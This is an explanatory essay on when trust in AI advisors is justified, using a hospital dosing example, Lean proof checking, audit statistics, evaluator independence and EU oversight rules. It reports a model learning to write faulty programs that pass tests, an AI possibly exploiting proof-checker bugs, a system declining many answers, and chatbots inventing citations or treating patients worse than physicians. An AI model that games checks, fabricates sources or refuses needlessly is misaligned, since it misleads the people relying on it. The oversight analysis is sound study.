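A hospital with a good advisor may still have reason to keep its reviewer, even if she lowers accuracy, because she can improve safety when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Used alone, the dosing advisor makes 48 mistakes in 1,000 changes, at a cost of 3,090. If the reviewer takes a quick look at each change the advisor passes, at a cost of 0.5 per change, she sends back 91 of them, including 15 of the 30 unsafe ones. Together they make 109 mistakes, and accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. But the total cost falls to about 2,430, because she stops half of the dangerous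 approvals.

### When the work can be checked

An overseer doesn't need to trust an advisor whose work she can check easily. If an AI reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers, and the AI's record and motives no longer matter.

The same now applies to some very hard problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a programming language for proofs, and verifying the result took another 17 hours. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the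 mathematics.

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything else, including AI-written code, as "untrusted search". If the kernel works and the theorem is the right one, we can accept a proof that passes the check regardless of how the AI found it or whether the AI was trying to mislead anyone.

The wording of the theorem is the more likely weak point. According to The Lean Language Reference, the check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning. In January 2026, a member of the Lean community's forum examined a public formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem that someone was using for a claimed solution, and concluded that the statement was probably wrong (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). If so, even a correct proof of it would not have solved the intended problem. A correct statement can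 also be misread. OpenAI's theorem resolves the prize problem in its official wording, but it concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force and doesn't show that a fluid without that force would do the same.

The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's developers fixed two in July 2026, either of which could let a malicious program pass off any statement as proved. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one of them, according to The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The other could defeat even Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Running a second, independently written checker helps, but Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that one set of files got past both the official kernel and a week-old version of such a checker through two unrelated bugs. Someone had to build those files deliberately, and a commenter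 on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had heard that these bugs show up only in adversarial examples. But an AI rewarded for anything the kernel accepts might produce such an example, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

The hospital in the dosing example could use the same method on part of its problem. It could require a machine-checked proof that the new code never exceeds the guideline's maximum dose for any permitted weight, age and level of kidney function. Suppose that 15 of the 30 unsafe changes the advisor approves break that rule, and that every other change comes with a valid proof. The risk in the remaining changes then falls from 3.3% to 1.7%, and accepting them becomes the cheapest choice.

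The other 15 are unsafe in ways that the rule doesn't mention. A reader's comment on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. A discussion on Hacker News describes a program in which a tester found two bugs despite a Lean proof of correctness. One came from a requirement that nobody had specified, and the other from the software that runs Lean programs. If the guideline's maximum is too high for premature babies, a proof that the code respects it will not protect them.

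### What unjustified distrust costs

Refusing to rely on an advisor has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, because nobody investigates a good change that never reached the wards. This can make refusal look like the cautious choice. Suppose the reviewer has time for only 300 full checks per 1,000 changes. With the advisor's confidence marks, she needs only 212, and the losses total 1,214. If she ignores the advisor, she must accept or reject 700 changes unchecked. Rejecting them leads to smaller losses than accepting them, but the total is still 3,750. About 630 of those 700 changes would have been safe.

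Distrust does the most damage when good advice sounds wrong. Grundmann uses the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three and staying only one, yet about 85% of people stay. Anyone who rejected an AI's advice to switch because it seemed absurd would halve their chance of winning. They could have checked the advice by playing a few dozen rounds with playing cards.

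Rejecting a change does little harm in the dosing case only because the old software works. If it were already giving some patients the wrong dose, the harm from rejecting a safe repair might be 150 instead of 5. A reviewer with no time to check the repair would then do better to accept it if the risk were below 60%, compared with about 5% for an ordinary change.

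## Arranging oversight so that trust can be justified

The patients in the dosing example never see the advisor's answers. They depend on the reviewer and the advisor together, and on the hospital that paired them. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi treat such a pair as what the public trusts. They reach the apparently paradoxical conclusion that to trust AI, people must trust its users not to trust it completely.

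This account builds on the idea that trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring. A reviewer who trusted the advisor completely would stop watching it, and the pair would be no safer than the advisor alone. The hospital has a similar problem, because good results give it a reason to monitor less, and monitoring less leaves it with less of the evidence that justified its trust. It therefore needs some checks that continue however well the advisor seems to be doing.

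### Answering before seeing the advice

A hospital can require the reviewer to record her own answer before she sees the advisor's. The advisor can't have influenced that first answer, so agreement between the two is better evidence. The hospital can also count how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in 2021. They asked 199 people to choose low-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals, most of them with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer first, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than showing the advice with an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Participants who enjoy effortful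 thinking benefited most.

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first may therefore make people stricter without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The added strictness could still be worthwhile in the dosing case, where a needless check counts as a loss of 2 and an unsafe approval as a loss of 100.

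*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* objects that cognitive forcing protects people only while they use the system that imposes it. This is a bigger problem for students than for a reviewer whose approvals all go through one system, although she could still ask a chatbot on her phone before using that system.

A busy reviewer can also defeat the procedure by entering "safe" every time and waiting for the advice. The hospital can detect this by checking whether she enters "safe" as often for unsafe changes as for safe ones. Reviewing every change in full before seeing the advice would use up most of the time the advisor was supposed to save, so the hospital might require it only for a random tenth of the changes.

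### Auditing a sample of real cases

Suppose the hospital also uses AI advisors for other work, and together they produce 2,000 outputs a month. A pharmacist fully checks 5% of these, chosen at random. If each output has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 checked outputs are right is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The pharmacist will therefore see no errors in 37% of months, although about 20 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong in a typical month. By the rule of three, a clean month is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The number of checks makes a large difference:

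| Outputs checked | Chance of seeing no error if 1% are wrong | If 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (1%) | 82% | 54% |
| 100 (5%) | 37% | 5% |
| 300 (15%) | 5% | under 0.1% |

An audit of this size prevents few errors directly. On average it finds one of the 20 wrong outputs, and the other 19 go into use. Its main purpose is to measure the error rate. As long as the advisors and their work stay the same, the hospital should combine results from different months, because making 100 checks a month for three months measures the rate as well as making 300 in one month.

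The hospital should also decide in advance how many errors will prompt an investigation. If it investigates whenever a month's 100 checks reveal four or more errors, a steady error rate of 1% will cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, the hospital has a 74% chance of noticing in the first month and a 93% chance within two.

It can learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating them where errors are likely or especially harmful. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 outputs concern premature babies and contain 12 of the 20 errors. A random audit of 100 outputs will include about ten of those 200. If the pharmacist instead checks 50 of them and 50 of the other 1,800, the chance that the month's audit finds no errors falls from 37% to about 4%. To estimate the overall error rate, she has to weight the two groups by their real sizes, because she has checked a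 much larger share of one than of the other.

Good evidence shows that audits can change how people behave. In an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, published in 2007, Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. A hospital's audits won't make an AI advisor more careful once its training is finished, but they might make the reviewers and the vendor more careful.

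Auditors also miss errors. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of the wrong outputs she checks, the chance of a clean month rises to 45%. She may miss more if she can see that both the advisor and the reviewer approved an output. The hospital can check for missed errors by giving some of the same outputs to a second auditor without showing the earlier verdicts. If the second auditor finds many more errors, the clean months were partly due to weak checking.

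### Keeping records by task and version

An audit result is useful only if the hospital knows which advisor produced the audited output. For each output, the hospital should record the task, the model version, the exact input, the answer, any stated confidence, the reviewer's decision, and what the hospital later learned. The hospital can then notice when an update has made the advisor worse at one task, even if the advisor's overall record still looks good.

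Testing both versions on the same cases makes a real difference in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose the old version is right on 180 of 200 past changes and the new one on 168. If the hospital tested each version on a different set of 200 changes, and the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. If it tested both on the same 200, their results might differ on only 20, with the old version right on 16 and the new one on four. Equally accurate versions would split at least that unevenly only about 1% of the time.

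These records become misleading if a vendor changes the model without changing its version number. The hospital can check for this by running the same private set of test cases every month. If the results shift sharply while the version number stays the same, the hospital should start a new record until it knows why.

### Rewarding people who find errors

A reviewer who gets praise for clearing the queue has little reason to look for mistakes. Paying people for accuracy has improved their answers in experiments, although Shaw and Nave's participants still did worse with a faulty chatbot despite pay and feedback. The reward also has to take false alarms into account. Suppose the hospital gives the reviewer *R* points for each unsafe change she sends for a full check and takes away *C* points for each safe one. If *p* is the chance that a change is unsafe, sending it is worthwhile for her when:

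Rp > C(1 − p), which means p > C / (R + C)

With the costs used earlier, the hospital wants a full check whenever the risk is above 2%, so *R* should be 49 times *C*. If *R* were only nine times *C*, she would do best to approve every change with a risk below 10%. With no penalty for false alarms, she could earn the most by sending every change for a full check.

Errors may be so rare that the reviewer stops noticing them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into luggage scans. A hospital could add changes it knows are unsafe to the reviewer's queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching the wards. This would give her more errors to find and show how many she catches. If she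 catches most of the planted errors but audits keep finding real ones she missed, the planted errors are probably too obvious.

Oversight should also reward both the reviewer and the advisor for admitting uncertainty. Developers often choose models by scores that favor guessing, as Kalai and colleagues explain. Users can discourage honest uncertainty too. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes AVA-AI, a system that more than 2,200 professionals have used. When it could draw on only about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, and users thought it wasn't very capable. After its collection grew to over 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to treat a refusal as a sign that the evidence was too weak. The system had also become much more useful by then, so it's hard to tell how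 much the lower refusal rate itself changed their attitude.

Rewarding uncertainty can lead the advisor or the reviewer to answer "unsure" to every difficult question, or even to every question. The hospital can detect this by checking whether "unsure" answers are still wrong more often than confident ones.

### Separating evaluation from approval

The hospital should not leave the evaluation to the manager who chose the advisor or to a team that will miss a deadline if a change fails. Even if they are honest, they decide which cases to test and what counts as an error, and these small choices can produce a good score.

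The clearest evidence for separating the two roles comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were above it. In an experiment published in 2013, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

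The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. But it does suggest that if an advisor's scores keep landing just above the pass mark, someone may be adjusting the test until the advisor passes. An evaluator who works for another organization can still have an incentive to do this if the vendor decides whether to rehire them.

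### What the advisor must provide

The hospital is responsible for all these measures. Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not justify relying on a generative AI's output, and that the system itself must also meet three conditions.

They call one condition epistemic humility. The system must make its limits clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, explain what to do about them, and keep the warning in place when the user asks for confirmation. ChatGPT failed this condition twice with the lawyers who cited invented cases, first when it supplied the cases and again when they asked it to confirm them.

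Epistemic access means that the user can, in practice, inspect and challenge the basis for an answer. Karnatak and colleagues cite a test in which legal research tools gave made-up or unsupported answers for 17% to 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that did not support their claims. Such a citation can be harder to catch than an invented one, because the user has to read the case and understand what the court decided.

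The remaining condition is resistance to epistemic injustice: a system must not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In the medical benchmark IatroBench, researchers gave AI models identical clinical facts, presented as either a patient's question or a physician's. The five models they compared gave physicians more complete guidance. For example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a medication dose, while a patient with the same problem got only a general suggestion to seek help.

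Karnatak and colleagues argue that all three conditions are necessary by imagining systems that meet only two. One is open to inspection and respectful but overconfident. Another is modest and respectful but impossible to check. A third is modest and easy to check but relies on sources that ignore some groups' experience. Each has a fault that meeting the other two conditions can't fix, but that doesn't prove that every user would be wrong to rely on it.

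The dosing advisor is a possible counterexample. It originally answered only "safe" or "unsafe", with no warning about its limits. But the hospital had measured the 3.3% risk in the changes the advisor passed, and had told the reviewer about those limits. She could therefore justifiably rely on the answer where that risk was acceptable.

Testing can replace access to a system's inner workings, as it does for the nurse's thermometer. Karnatak and colleagues come close to accepting this for systems whose workings are trade secrets, since they would allow other audit mechanisms, ways of contesting an answer, or summaries of the evidence instead of full disclosure.

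Whether an AI advisor treats people justly is partly a matter of accuracy. Karnatak and colleagues describe a test of three models that ranked résumés. When only the name changed, the models favored names associated with White people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. A recruiter shouldn't rely on that ranking, because it depends partly on the applicant's name, which has no bearing on the job. In the medical example, the advice to seek help may be true, so a test that looks only for false statements would miss the problem. An AI judge found no harm from missing information in 73% of the answers that a physician had rated harmful because of omissions. Even so, the psychiatrist may be justified in relying on the fuller answer. The unequal treatment is a strong reason not to offer the system to patients, but it doesn't make the instructions it gives the psychiatrist less reliable.

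The three conditions are useful to check before buying an AI advisor. But they make more sense as strict requirements for a patient using a chatbot alone than for a reviewer whose hospital can supply the missing evidence.

### When the developer holds the evidence

A hospital can test an advisor's answers, but it usually can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own tests found. It has to rely on the developer, or on someone the developer has given access, for that information. A recent example concerns how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

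METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and looked at benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

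Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. METR was still free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

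By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, the public's trust in METR's conclusion is warranted only if different evidence would have led METR to publish a different conclusion. There is good reason to think it would have, because METR saw the evidence and has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier risk report from the company did not adequately support its own conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

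METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic said publicly and privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

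The public still can't check how METR weighed the redacted evidence, so an honest mistake could go unnoticed. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate based on Anthropic's benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that progress has sped up, but less reason to rely on the figure of two.

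METR's independence also has limits. It took no payment from Anthropic for the work, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account, but disclosing that the check was dropped doesn't replace it.

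Other people's agreement with METR's conclusions adds only limited support. Cotra, who wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also draws on the public version. They may be right about what follows from METR's findings, but they can't confirm the redacted evidence. Anthropic can, and it broadly agrees with the conclusions. Its agreement is some evidence, especially since it had earlier given a lower figure publicly, but a company preparing to sell shares may also benefit from a reputation for fast progress.

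A developer's power to block publication can make a favorable review weaker evidence of safety, even if the developer never changes a word. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions and let them publish. But suppose a safe developer has a 90% chance of a favorable review and an unsafe one has a 20% chance, so a favorable review has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of safety. If a developer can secretly commission three independent reviews and publish only the best, an unsafe developer has a 49% chance of getting at least one favorable review, and a safe one is almost certain to get one. The likelihood ratio of a favorable published review then falls to about 2. Announcing each review before it starts would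 prevent this, because people could ask what happened to the unpublished ones.

Letting a second outsider see the evidence in confidence would also help. On December 4, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf to give a committee of British MPs the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Confidential access would let someone contradict METR without giving the material to Anthropic's competitors, though the committee would probably need expert help to assess it.

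A hospital should likewise ask its vendor who chose and paid the outside evaluator, whether the vendor could block publication, and what the evaluator asked to see but did not get.

### Rules that require human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much, but the article does not require proof that overseers resist it.

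Under the original Act, these rules would have started to apply to many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to either group in December 2026. Once it applies, it may cover software that calculates doses but not an advisor that only reviews changes to the code.

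Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then give false assurance, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. That person may also take the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies should first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then submit this evidence to public review.

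Sarah Sterz and colleagues replied in 2024 with four conditions for effective oversight. They argue that an overseer needs enough power to affect the outcome, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer with forty changes in her queue may have full authority to reject any of them but too little time to learn which ones she should reject. Their account answers the claim that human oversight can't work, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, because a hospital can satisfy the four conditions on paper without knowing how many errors its reviewer catches.

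Johann Laux goes further toward Green's position. He argues that institutions should expect human overseers to fail and build distrust of them into the system, for instance by requiring them to justify their decisions and by having several people decide together. In 2025, Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier also criticized the AI Act for making developers mainly responsible for overseers' awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on how a workplace uses the system. For example, a warning on the screen doesn't reduce the workload of a reviewer with forty changes in the queue.

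A hospital can apply Green's test before it counts its reviewer as a safeguard. It could mix unsafe changes that the advisor has already passed into her ordinary work. If she catches half of them, her review cuts the risk in approved changes from 3.3% to about 1.7%. If she catches only one in ten, the risk is still about 3%, even though the hospital could truthfully tell its patients that a human reviews every change.
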